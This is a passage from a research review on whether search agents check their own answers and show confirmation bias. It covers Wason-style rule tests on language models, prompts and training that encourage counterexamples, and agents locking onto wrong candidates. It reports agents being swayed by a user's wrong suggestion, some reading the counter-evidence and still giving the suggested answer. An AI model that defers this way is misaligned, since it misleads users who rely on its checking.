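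But a low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, accuracy on GAIA started at 29.5% and never rose above 32.5%. GPT-4.1 had more errors to fix than Claude but fixed fewer. The check and the repairs both depend on the model's ability, so a weaker model may miss more errors and make less use of the feedback.

It is hard to say how much of Claude's eight-point gain on GAIA came from the feedback, because Wan and colleagues report no comparison with an agent that simply tried again as many times. GLM-4.5 also gained eight points when Zeng and colleagues told it to keep searching, without any verdict on its answer. Extra searching alone can therefore produce a gain of this size, though the two gains aren't directly comparable because the models and benchmarks differ.

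### Checking steps before there is an answer

All of these checks happen only after the agent has a complete answer, when an early mistake may already have affected every later step. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question asking how old the US president's wife was when Egypt and Israel signed the Camp David Accords in 1978. An agent that wrongly assumes that Ronald Reagan was president can find the right birth date for his wife and calculate her age correctly. Each of those steps would pass a check on its own, but the answer would still be wrong.

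The system splits the question into smaller ones and has a separate verifier check each finding before other steps use it. The verifier must decide whether the cited evidence supports the finding and rules out plausible alternatives. It would reject Reagan because he was not in office in 1978. Ruling out alternatives is useful because a wrong answer can meet most of the conditions in a question, as Gemini-3-flash's did.

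The system answered 73.3% of 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, 16 points more than the best of seven other systems that used the same language model. Verification accounts for only part of the gain, because the system also plans its searches and stores its findings differently. When Turali and colleagues tested verification, planning and storage separately, each improved performance.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) describes an agent, H1, that uses checks both while it works and at the end. A local verifier evaluates plans, tool calls and changes of hypothesis, and the agent can reconsider a step before moving on. A global verifier then reviews the whole trajectory, compares candidate solutions and picks the one with the most coherent chain of evidence.

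The timing of a check matters because these agents lose access to older search results. To save space, MiroThinker-1.7, the agent on which H1 builds, keeps all its earlier reasoning and actions in its context but only its five most recent tool results. The MiroMind Team found that dropping older results did little harm to performance. But at the end of a long search, the agent can re-read a conclusion it drew from an early page but can't test it against that page without opening it again. Checking the conclusion when it is drawn avoids this problem because the page is still in context.

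Unlike the agents that Zeng and colleagues told to continue, MiroThinker-1.7 starts again from the question alone if it runs out of turns without a valid answer. It discards everything from the failed attempt, so a bad early guess can't influence the next one.

H1 scored 88.2% on BrowseComp, but that total doesn't separate the effect of catching mistakes early from the effect of choosing among several solutions. Testing the verifiers only on questions that the agent fails without them wouldn't isolate their effect either, because the agent might solve some of those questions just by trying again. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 questions and fails 50. If it retries those 50 without a verifier, it will solve about 25, so a similar gain with a verifier could come from the retry alone.

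Rerunning the agent without a verifier on the chosen questions would remove this bias. Even then, a gain on hard questions would overstate the benefit across the whole benchmark, because the agent gets many hard questions wrong and few right, so there are many errors to correct and few right answers to spoil.

### When the agent already has the evidence

More searching can help only if the agent lacks the evidence it needs. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* by tracing evidence from the search to the verdict as a small open-weight model (9 billion parameters) checked 293 factual claims from three datasets. The experiment separates finding evidence from judging it more clearly than the experiments on agents do, but it doesn't test self-verification, because the model did not write the claims.

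In the simplest procedure, the program searched once, using the claim as the query, and passed up to eight passages to a judge. In other procedures, the model either assessed whether the evidence was sufficient and searched again if it wasn't, or planned a set of questions first. In the most flexible procedure, an agent chose its own searches and which passages to read.

The researchers first used small collections of text that held the evidence for the claims. A single search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The more elaborate procedures made two to nine times as many calls to the model but did not consistently improve accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the single search had left almost no evidence to find.

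With the single search, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence did settle. In 33 of those cases, the judge had received all the evidence. It left 15 of them undecided, and an automatic check overturned its verdict on the other 18.

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge correctly reasoned that this refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The automatic check found that no passage supported the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information". The check had detected a real error but replaced it with another wrong answer. A second search would not have helped, because the first had already found the right passage.

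Pavlíček and colleagues then repeated the test with full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Finding evidence was much harder, and accuracy after a single search fell by 17 to 29 points. This time the extra searches did change which passages the judge read, but none of the procedures recovered the lost accuracy. The agent that chose its own searches also showed no clear gain on 714 further claims.

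An extra search can even remove useful evidence. The judge could read only eight passages, and the program chose them again after each search. To check whether the founder of a company was born in France, the judge might need one passage that names the founder, one that gives the town of birth and one that places the town in France. If a later search finds a passage that looks more relevant to the claim, that passage can replace one of those three, leaving the judge with less of the evidence it needs.

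## Do agents look for evidence that would prove them wrong?

A check can correct a wrong answer only if it turns up evidence against that answer, and the agent decides what to look for. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence that supports what a person already believes. Two studies from 2026 adapt classic psychology experiments on this bias to language models. In one, models try to discover a hidden rule, and in the other, agents search small collections of documents.

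### Wason's rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students had to discover the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. They wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

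One 19-year-old student went through five rules in 17 minutes:

| Numbers tested | Did they fit? | Rule announced | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24, 1 3 5 | Yes, all | Add two each time | No |
| 2 6 10, 1 50 99 | Yes, both | The middle number is the mean of the other two | No |
| 3 10 17, 0 3 6 | Yes, both | Neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount | No |
| 12 8 4 | No | Add the same number each time | No |
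| 1 4 9 | Yes | Any three numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |

Her first four sets all went up by two, so each "yes" fit both her guess and every broader rule. The set 1, 4, 9 would have refuted all four of her wrong rules, but she tried it last.

Another student got the rule right the first time she announced it by dropping features of her number sets one after another. She began with even numbers rising in equal steps, then tried a falling series, even numbers in unequal steps, and finally sets that included odd numbers.

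To measure the difference, Wason divided the number of sets that contradicted a student's stated reasons by the number that fitted them. The six students who got the rule right at their first announcement averaged 1.79, or nearly two contradicting sets for each one that fitted. The 22 who got it wrong averaged 0.24, or about one contradicting set for every four that fitted. The successful students also tested more than twice as many sets before announcing a rule.

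In more than half of the cases where Wason told students their rule was wrong, the next set they tested still fitted that rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was a new one.

### When a test that should succeed can still refute a guess

It would be easy to conclude that people should test cases that break their guess. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, objected that this advice depends on the rule. They call a test positive if the guess predicts a "yes" and negative if it predicts a "no". For someone who thinks the numbers must rise by two, 6, 8, 10 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one. Whether either kind can refute the guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule:

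| True rule | The guess "rises by two" is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None exists | 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | None exists |

Wason chose a rule that would make most people's guesses too narrow. Outside the laboratory, people rarely know whether their guess is too narrow or too broad.

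Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often more likely than negative tests to expose an error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 stars have planets, and an astronomer's theory picks out 100 stars, 60 of them correctly. The theory wrongly includes 40 stars and misses 40 that have planets. Examining one of the 100 picked stars (a positive test) has a 40% chance of refuting the theory, compared with about 4% for one of the other 900 (a negative test). Positive tests have this advantage whenever the property is rare and the guess covers roughly the right number of cases.

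A test is therefore useful if it could prove the guess wrong, whatever answer the tester expects. For example, an agent that believes the cartoon is *Animaniacs* might look up when its production companies were founded, expecting one to date from the 1970s. This is a positive test, but it could still rule out *Animaniacs* if none of the companies dates from that decade.

But web searches rarely give results as clear as the answers Wason gave. The FineVerify experiments showed that a search about a wrong answer often finds nothing that supports or contradicts it. An agent that counts the lack of a contradiction as support can therefore run many positive tests without rejecting the answer.

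### Language models on Wason's task

Early work on language models looked for biases in single answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of them. But the models answered prompts without gathering evidence, so the results can't show how a model chooses what to test.

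In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's task to observe that choice. Each of their 80 test episodes began with three numbers that fitted four possible rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "never increasing", "all positive" and "contains a prime". The model guessed the hidden rule, proposed three numbers, learned whether they fitted the rule, and guessed again, for up to 45 turns. It received no feedback on its guesses. An episode counted as a success if any guess was right.

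To calculate the ratio, the researchers had another model turn each guess into a short program, then ran the program on the next numbers proposed to see whether those numbers fit the guess.

In one illustration, the hidden rule is "all even" and the model starts with 12, −36, −36. It guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal, then tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. Both fit the rule, so the model keeps its wrong guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have refuted that guess.

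The study's eleven models include three Qwen3 models counted twice, once with their thinking (reasoning) mode on and once with it off. With the basic instructions, all eleven ran more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Their ratios of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and their success rates from 6% to 73%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, with a ratio of 0.66.

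Thinking mode helped the Qwen3 models find the rule but made them run a smaller share of incompatible tests:

| | Success without thinking | Success with thinking | Ratio without thinking | Ratio with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

A possible explanation is that a thinking model considers several rules before it states one. Testing 8, 10, 12, which fits "rises by two", can rule out "the numbers add up to 12", another rule that fits 2, 4, 6. The ratio can't measure whether a test rules out a guess that the model considered but didn't state.

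### Prompting models to seek counterexamples

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two methods psychologists had developed for people. In the first, Think-in-Opposites, they told the model to pick a feature of the last example, imagine numbers with the opposite feature, and test whether they still fit the rule. In the second, Dual-Goal, they gave the model two rules to discover. They called numbers that fit the hidden rule DAX and all others MED, so the model had to describe both groups.

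The reported rise in average success from 42% to 56% with these prompts covers only the six models in thinking mode. Dual-Goal raised their average to 57% and Think-in-Opposites raised it to 55%. For the five models without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised success from 19% to 25%, while Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. The prompts seem to help most when a model can think through what an opposite case would look like.

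Across the models and prompts, higher ratios went with higher success. But this doesn't show that incompatible tests caused the success, because a more capable model might both test more widely and make better guesses. A follow-up experiment, which gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and allowed only four tests, also leaves the cause uncertain. With Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-14B's ratio rose from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79.2%. Qwen3-8B's ratio rose from 0.55 to 0.92, and its success rate rose by about nine points.

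Klayman and Ha's objection also applies to the ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues justify following Wason's method by saying that their hidden rules are generally broad, but some are narrow, such as one that requires all three numbers to be cubes. Under that rule, a model that guessed "exactly two numbers are odd" could test 3, 4, 5, get a "no" and reject its guess. The ratio counts that test as compatible, even though it disproved a wrong guess, as a good test should.

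### Training the habit into a model

A prompt has to be added for each task, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train the habit into the models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs or on its own outputs from a different prompt. They recorded tests that models had proposed under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then trained models to produce the same tests with only the basic instructions. The hidden rules in the training set differed from those in the final evaluation.

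Training Qwen3-32B on its own Think-in-Opposites tests raised its success rate from 41% to 64%. Training Qwen3-8B on its own tests raised its rate from 21% to 35%, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. The smaller model reached 59% when trained on the larger model's Think-in-Opposites tests, but 44% when trained on tests the larger model wrote under the basic instructions. Much of the smaller model's gain therefore came from learning from a stronger model.

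The training also raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 77% on another task, in which the models had to work out which objects turned on a machine and in what combination. The smaller Qwen3-8B, trained on its own tests, improved only from 32% to 34%, which could be chance.

They then tested the same trained models on competition mathematics, which had not been part of this training. When a model answered incorrectly, the program told it so and asked it to review its work and try again, up to five times. These are the shares of problems solved by the last attempt:

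| | AIME 2025 | Beyond AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 80% | 54% |

Only the smaller model's gains were statistically significant. Surprisingly, practice at a number-guessing game helped with mathematics, perhaps because the trained model is more likely to abandon its first approach.

However, the result is about repairing errors, not detecting them. As in the early experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised, the program used the answer key to decide when the model should try again, so accuracy could not fall. An agent without an answer key would first have to notice its own mistake.

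### Agents that search with a wrong answer in mind

A research agent has to decide which documents to look for, read and believe, and can't ask for a "yes" or "no" on each guess. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded these decisions separately. Their study used ten models and 1,000 fictional worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events, so the models could not already know the answers. An agent could search by keyword, which returned up to three titles with a few words of text, or open a document in full.

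In the experiment on confirmation bias, one question asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents supported the right answer, Dagny Vantiel, and three supported Maren Corvane. The agent could work out which was right because first-hand records from the time named Vantiel and only later records named Corvane. It had eight tool calls in total.

Xiao and Yu had each agent answer the same questions from the same documents, with and without a wrong suggestion from the user. In the suggestion, the user named a wrong answer, said they believed it was right but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. This lowered accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The comparison excludes Claude Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

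The table shows what happened to the counter-evidence, here the documents supporting the right answer. Each pair gives the figure without the suggestion, then with it:

| | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence in search results | Counter-evidence opened | Gave the wrong candidate after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
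| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |

GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed at the search stage, by not retrieving the evidence against the user's suggestion. When the user suggested an answer, 79% of Luna's queries contained the suggested name, compared with 14% when the user didn't. The search tool matched keywords, so a query about Corvane tended to return documents that named Corvane. Luna may have been looking for support, or it may have searched for the name because the user asked it to check it. Either way, this was a positive test that was unlikely to refute the suggestion, because the collection contained documents that supported it.

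Qwen3-Next's search results usually included counter-evidence, but the model often didn't open it. When such evidence appeared, the model opened a document containing it in 77% of cases without the suggestion but only 39% with it. The model may still have seen some of the opposing case, because the few words shown in the results could reveal which candidate a document favoured.

GLM-5 opened counter-evidence about as often with the suggestion as without it. But among the runs in which it opened counter-evidence, the share that ended with the wrong candidate rose from 1% without the suggestion to 25% with it. An agent that fails this way can show the user a record that it read both sides and still return the answer the user suggested.

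### Telling the agent to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two extra instructions on six of the models, always with a wrong suggestion from the user. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with no extra instruction:

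| | Search for counter-evidence: opened it | Search for counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened it | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

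Telling both GPT-5.6 models to search for counter-evidence led them to find more of it and give more right answers. Telling them to read both sides helped only about half as much, possibly because an agent can't read about a candidate that its searches never found.

With the instruction, GLM-5 gained 30.1 points even though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. That is more than the 21.2 points it had lost because of the user's suggestion, so the instruction probably did more than cancel the user's influence. It may have led GLM-5 to make more careful comparisons between the documents it was already reading.

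MiniMax M2.5 opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. The experiment doesn't explain why, but it shows that the number of opposing sources an agent reads is a poor measure of how well it checks an answer. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and the drops in MiniMax's accuracy are large enough that developers should test such an instruction on each model before relying on it.

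In these tests, the user's suggestion was always wrong, so an agent that automatically rejected it would have had an advantage. To find out whether the instruction improves judgement, researchers would also need to give it to agents whose leading answer is right and count how many abandon that answer.

### Whose guess is the agent defending?

The large losses in this experiment came from a user's suggestion, whereas in self-verification the agent checks its own answer. An agent might accept a user's suggestion because it trusts the user or because training has made it too agreeable (sycophancy). Luna's accuracy also rose by 30.5 points when the user suggested the right answer, which is consistent with an agent that gives a lot of weight to what the user says, whether or not it also favours evidence for its own beliefs.

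Xiao and Yu also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching. The effects were smaller and less consistent, with changes in accuracy between −6.0 and +9.5 points. Only GLM-5's 9.5-point gain was detectable, so there was no clear harm from a self-generated guess.

The experiment also differs from an agent re-checking its own candidate answer. The agent had to guess about fictional people before it had read anything. A name the agent made up would probably have no supporting documents, while the user's wrong suggestion had three. A real candidate answer usually comes after some searching, when the agent has already found evidence that seems to support it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how strongly agents defend conclusions they have reached themselves.

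### The first result on the page

Even without a suggested answer, the order of search results can influence an agent. In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of results to contain one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one unrelated document. They swapped the positions of the two supporting documents. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open two documents.

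Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. Missing responses made the result for Claude Fable 5 uncertain. GLM-5's effect was small partly because it declined to choose in 89% of its runs.

The models went wrong in different ways here too. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142. MiniMax opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them.

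When Xiao and Yu instead put all the relevant documents in the prompt and removed the search tool, order had a detectable effect on only one model, Qwen3-Next. This suggests that searching makes agents more sensitive to order, but the balance of evidence could also differ between the two setups. The full set contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent that searched and opened one of each had evenly balanced evidence, so order may only have broken a tie. A larger search budget might reduce the effect.

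### Continuing after a dead end

The third experiment tested whether agents continue along an unproductive route because they have already worked on it. People often do this, and psychologists call it the sunk-cost effect. In one question, agents had to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. They could find the answer through the curator's biography, but another route, through the organising committee, led nowhere.

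Before the agent began, Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten invented steps into its record, as if it had already been searching along the dead end. For comparison, other runs began with ten steps of similar length about unrelated documents, or with no earlier work. The agent then had 12 calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted it as changing direction if at least one search returned mostly documents from the right route.

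With no earlier work, every model tested found the right route in every run. Adding unrelated steps lowered only Qwen3-Next's success rate, to 87%. After ten dead-end steps, its rate was 23.5%, and most of that drop appeared after the first two. The success rates of seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 points lower after dead-end steps than after unrelated ones, while MiniMax's didn't fall. Most agents therefore still changed direction in more than four runs out of five.

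Describing the dead-end work as the agent's own rather than as notes from a previous assistant made no detectable difference to where any model searched next. The steps were identical in both versions, so the content of the work seems to have mattered more than who had supposedly done it. The experiment did not measure how leniently agents grade their own answers.

Inserted steps may not affect an agent in the same way as searches it has chosen itself. In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu therefore let the agent choose its own searches but rigged the results of the first five to favour the dead end. Opus 5 made a sixth, normal search in 99.5% of runs and changed direction in 85% of those. Qwen3-Next reached the sixth search in only 12.5% of runs, but it changed direction in 24 of those 25. Many of the other runs ended before the agent had a fair chance to find the right route, because it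 either answered too soon or spent its remaining calls reading documents.

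## What happens in a long search after an early wrong answer?

The experiments with planted hypotheses and dead ends show how agents handle errors that researchers gave them. In an ordinary trajectory, the agent produces the wrong answer itself, and researchers have to work out whether it failed because it held on to that answer or because it never found the right one.

### How often one wrong answer takes over the search

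In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the runs in which agents got stuck on a wrong answer. They ran several search systems on 300 BrowseComp questions, using OpenAI's o3 (2025). Another copy of o3 judged each run from the question, the right answer and the agent's search queries. It labelled a run as confirmation bias if at least half of the agent's searches were about the same wrong answer.

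The last column below, derived from their figures, shows the largest share of wrong runs that could have the label, assuming no labelled run ended with the right answer.

| | Right answers | Runs labelled as confirmation bias | Labelled runs as a share of wrong runs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.0% | 9.3% | 10% |
| Search-o1 | 48.3% | 9.3% | 18% |
| Hugging Face Open Deep Research | 20.0% | 6.7% | 8% |
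| SLIM (their own system) | 56.0% | 9.7% | 22% |

By this measure, at least three-quarters of the wrong runs failed in some other way. More often, the judge found that the main problem was the opposite one, queries too generic to narrow the search (34% to 59% of runs).

The share is highest for the two most accurate systems. They solve more of the easier questions, so their remaining failures may be on questions with a tempting wrong answer. They can also search for longer. ReAct put the full text of every result into its context and usually filled it within ten searches, which left little time to get stuck.

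The label can miss bias and can also be applied where there is none. The judge read only the queries, which don't show whether an agent was trying to support a candidate or rule it out. An agent could get the label for carefully testing a wrong candidate against every clue before dropping it. The label would not apply to an agent that made 40 unfocused searches and then accepted a wrong name after two quick look-ups, although its check was much worse.

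Yen and colleagues illustrate the label with a question about a person who took a job as a coordinator in 2012 and was later promoted, released a debut single between 2010 and 2015, and has a child born in the United States. The answer is the Kenyan actor Nick Mutuma. The agent's first query was about a "filipina actress", and its 48th was still about marketing coordinators in the Philippines, although none of these clues mentions the Philippines. The agent had fixed on a type of person, rather than a specific name, before it saw any search results.

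### Two searches that stayed with the wrong person

*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run by Flash-Searcher, a system that plans several lines of search at the start and follows them on a fixed schedule. Flash-Searcher had to identify an actor who appeared in a historical drama at 38, played a foreigner at 52 and an alcoholic at 54, and had parts in hit television series at about 60 and at 66.

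Flash-Searcher settled on Ding Yongdai at its second action, but the right answer was Li Jianyi. Later searches found weak matches for several other clues, but nothing about Ding playing an alcoholic. From about the 14th action, it tried repeatedly to show that he had played one in 2012, trying different character names and replacing "alcoholic" with words such as "drunkard". It found no such role and still answered Ding Yongdai.

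The first search for that role was a good test because it could have counted against Ding. A credited television role usually leaves some trace online, so each failed search made him a little less likely to be the answer. Flash-Searcher just reworded the query after each failure. There was a similar problem with scoring in the FineVerify experiments, where accuracy fell sharply when the program passed conditions it couldn't confirm.

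*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another case, a BrowseComp run by an agent using Qwen3-32B. The agent linked the question's clues to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic, although nothing it had retrieved supported the link. It then gathered more information about Mars. Some of it contradicted the question's conditions, but the agent kept collecting evidence about him and ended with a wrong answer.

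This is closer to confirmation bias as psychologists use the term, because the agent had the counter-evidence in its context and didn't change course. It resembles GLM-5's behaviour in Xiao and Yu's experiment, where the model opened documents with evidence against the user's suggestion and still often chose it. But Sang and colleagues don't establish whether the agent noticed the contradictions and explained them away or never compared the facts with the question.

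### How an unsupported guess reaches the answer

A wrong guess does the most damage when later searches depend on it, as in the example of the agent that assumed Reagan was president in 1978. To trace these dependencies, Sang and colleagues turned each trajectory into a graph. Each search query is a point, and an arrow joins two queries if the later one used a fact from the earlier one's results. Other arrows show which results support the final answer. If a name or date came from neither the question nor a search result, the graph marks it as the model's prior knowledge. A language model draws most of the arrows, and its graphs agreed well with 100 that people had checked (an average F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

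They built graphs for 1,350 trajectories, covering five agents and 270 questions, and tested which features of a graph separated an agent's right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right run scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

On BrowseComp, counting how many of the question's conditions appeared anywhere in the agent's queries gave an AUC of 0.46, while counting only the conditions on the main chain of evidence leading to the answer gave 0.76. An agent can therefore search for every clue in a question and learn nothing useful about its answer, because it may not use the results to reach its conclusion.

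It also matters where a guess enters the search, and one that the agent tries and abandons is mostly harmless. Sang and colleagues combined several features into one score on WebWalker-Hard, a set of questions whose conditions an agent can check separately. The score's AUC was 0.78 when it penalised prior knowledge anywhere in the trajectory, and 0.84 when it penalised only prior knowledge in the searches that supported the answer.

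Sang and colleagues examined 100 runs in which the score and the result disagreed, and 68 of them were well-organised searches that ended in a wrong answer. The Bruno Mars run, one of the 68, scored well because the agent had connected its searches neatly to the question's conditions, and the score doesn't measure whether the facts satisfy those conditions.

The Qwen3-32B agent produced 32 of the 68 runs, although it searched the least. Its BrowseComp graphs had a median of six points, compared with 103 for the MiroThinker agent, which produced only three of the runs. The Qwen agent produced more partly because it got more questions wrong, but these runs also made up a larger share of its errors (14%, compared with 2% for MiroThinker). An agent can therefore lock onto a wrong answer in a short search, and may do so more easily when it searches too little to find a competing answer.

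Reviewing the full record after a search is only a partial safeguard against wrong answers. Sang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the full record of each search and asked it to judge the answer without doing any searches itself. Their figures imply that it rejected 93% of the wrong answers but also 53% of the right ones. The graph score rejected about 80% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, but it had an advantage because its cut-off was tuned on graded answers to other questions.

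### Keeping other candidates open

Shi and colleagues built TreeSeeker to stop an agent from putting its whole search into one candidate. The system splits a question into smaller goals and keeps a separate branch for each way of reaching a goal, such as a different source or hypothesis. Each branch has its own notes on evidence, conflicts and failures. In every round, the model chooses one of three moves for each unfinished goal that is ready to search:

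- *Exploit* continues the most promising branch.
- *Explore* tries alternatives whose value is still uncertain.
- *Prune* stops a line of search that is going nowhere and returns to an earlier point.

To choose a move, the model rates each one's value, uncertainty and risk as low (0), medium (1) or high (2). The score is value plus uncertainty minus risk. Uncertainty adds to the score because the agent can learn more from a search with an unpredictable result. Suppose another search about Ding Yongdai has medium value, low uncertainty and high risk, so it scores −1. Looking at other actors has medium value, high uncertainty and medium risk, so it scores 2, and the system explores.

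The model supplies the ratings itself, which is the weak point. If it is convinced that Ding is the answer, it could rate another search about him as valuable and safe. The instructions therefore include a limit that depends less on the model's judgement. After choosing the same branch eight times without finding useful evidence, the model may reset it, and after 12 times it must. A reset replaces the branch's old notes with a short warning about what went wrong, and the agent can try the branch again later.

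On the question about the actor, TreeSeeker used the historical drama and the two hit series to narrow the search to Li Jianyi. Its general searches for an actor who had played an alcoholic returned mostly irrelevant pages, so it pruned them. It then searched for Li's name, a particular series and the words "alcoholic father", and found a radio station's page confirming the role.

TreeSeeker's last query named a candidate and was meant to find support for him, like the queries that had kept Flash-Searcher on the wrong answer. As Klayman and Ha argued about people, a test that expects a "yes" can be a good one. TreeSeeker's search worked because other clues had already pointed to Li, whereas Flash-Searcher had chosen Ding on almost no evidence and had no rule for dropping him.

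A second example shows how a partial match can mislead a search. The question described a traditional performance that has Han Chinese origins, three stages of development and an exaggerated style, is often staged around the Chinese New Year, and is listed as cultural heritage by several regions. Flash-Searcher found Tunpu Dixi, a masked folk opera that fits some of these clues, and kept searching for evidence that it fitted the rest. TreeSeeker first compared several kinds of performance and reached the right answer, Nuo opera.

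With GPT-5.2 as the underlying model, TreeSeeker was more accurate than Flash-Searcher on all three benchmarks:

| | Flash-Searcher | TreeSeeker |
|---|---|---|
| xbench-DeepSearch | 50.7% | 56.3% |
| BrowseComp (100 questions) | 43.0% | 47.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese version (100 questions) | 40.3% | 43.0% |

The figures are averages of three runs. TreeSeeker also made fewer tool calls per question on xbench-DeepSearch (72 compared with 90), so its better results didn't come from searching more. When Shi and colleagues removed the explore and prune moves, accuracy on that benchmark fell from 56.3% to 48.0%.

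Shi and colleagues don't count how often either system locked onto a wrong candidate, so we can't tell whether TreeSeeker works by preventing this. Pruning made up only 5% of its moves, while exploring made up 43%. Much of the benefit may come from trying more routes to the answer, which helps an agent whether it has a wrong candidate or none.

### When the agent never finds the right document

A long search may end in a wrong answer because the agent never found the information it needed, though this can look like stubbornness. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, examined this explanation with six open-weight agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. People had already marked which of the benchmark's roughly 100,000 documents contain enough information to work out each answer, so the researchers could check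 whether an agent had ever retrieved one.

Wrong trajectories were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as right ones. Depending on the agent, 48% to 64% of the wrong trajectories never retrieved a document containing the answer. An agent that hasn't retrieved such a document has good reason to keep searching, and its failure can be explained without assuming bias.

The same pattern appears when different agents attempt the same question, so the longer searches that hard questions require don't fully explain it. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a document containing the answer, those agents were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the rest. Where agents disagreed about the answer, the ones that got it right made 14 fewer searches on average.

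Most of the extra searching achieved very little. In wrong trajectories, agents found their last new piece of relevant evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 searches later, on average, than in right ones. After that last find, they kept searching for three to six times as long as successful agents did. Liu, Zhu and colleagues interpret this continued searching mostly as a symptom of failure, and the comparison between agents on the same question supports that interpretation.

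The 48% to 64% figure includes runs that ended without an answer, often because the agent ran out of room or time. Counting only confident wrong answers, the share in which Kimi K2.6 had retrieved no answer-bearing document falls from 48% to 24%, so it had retrieved at least one in about three-quarters of those cases. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the share falls from 57% to 39%. The shares for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both above half, would hardly change because these agents almost always gave an answer.

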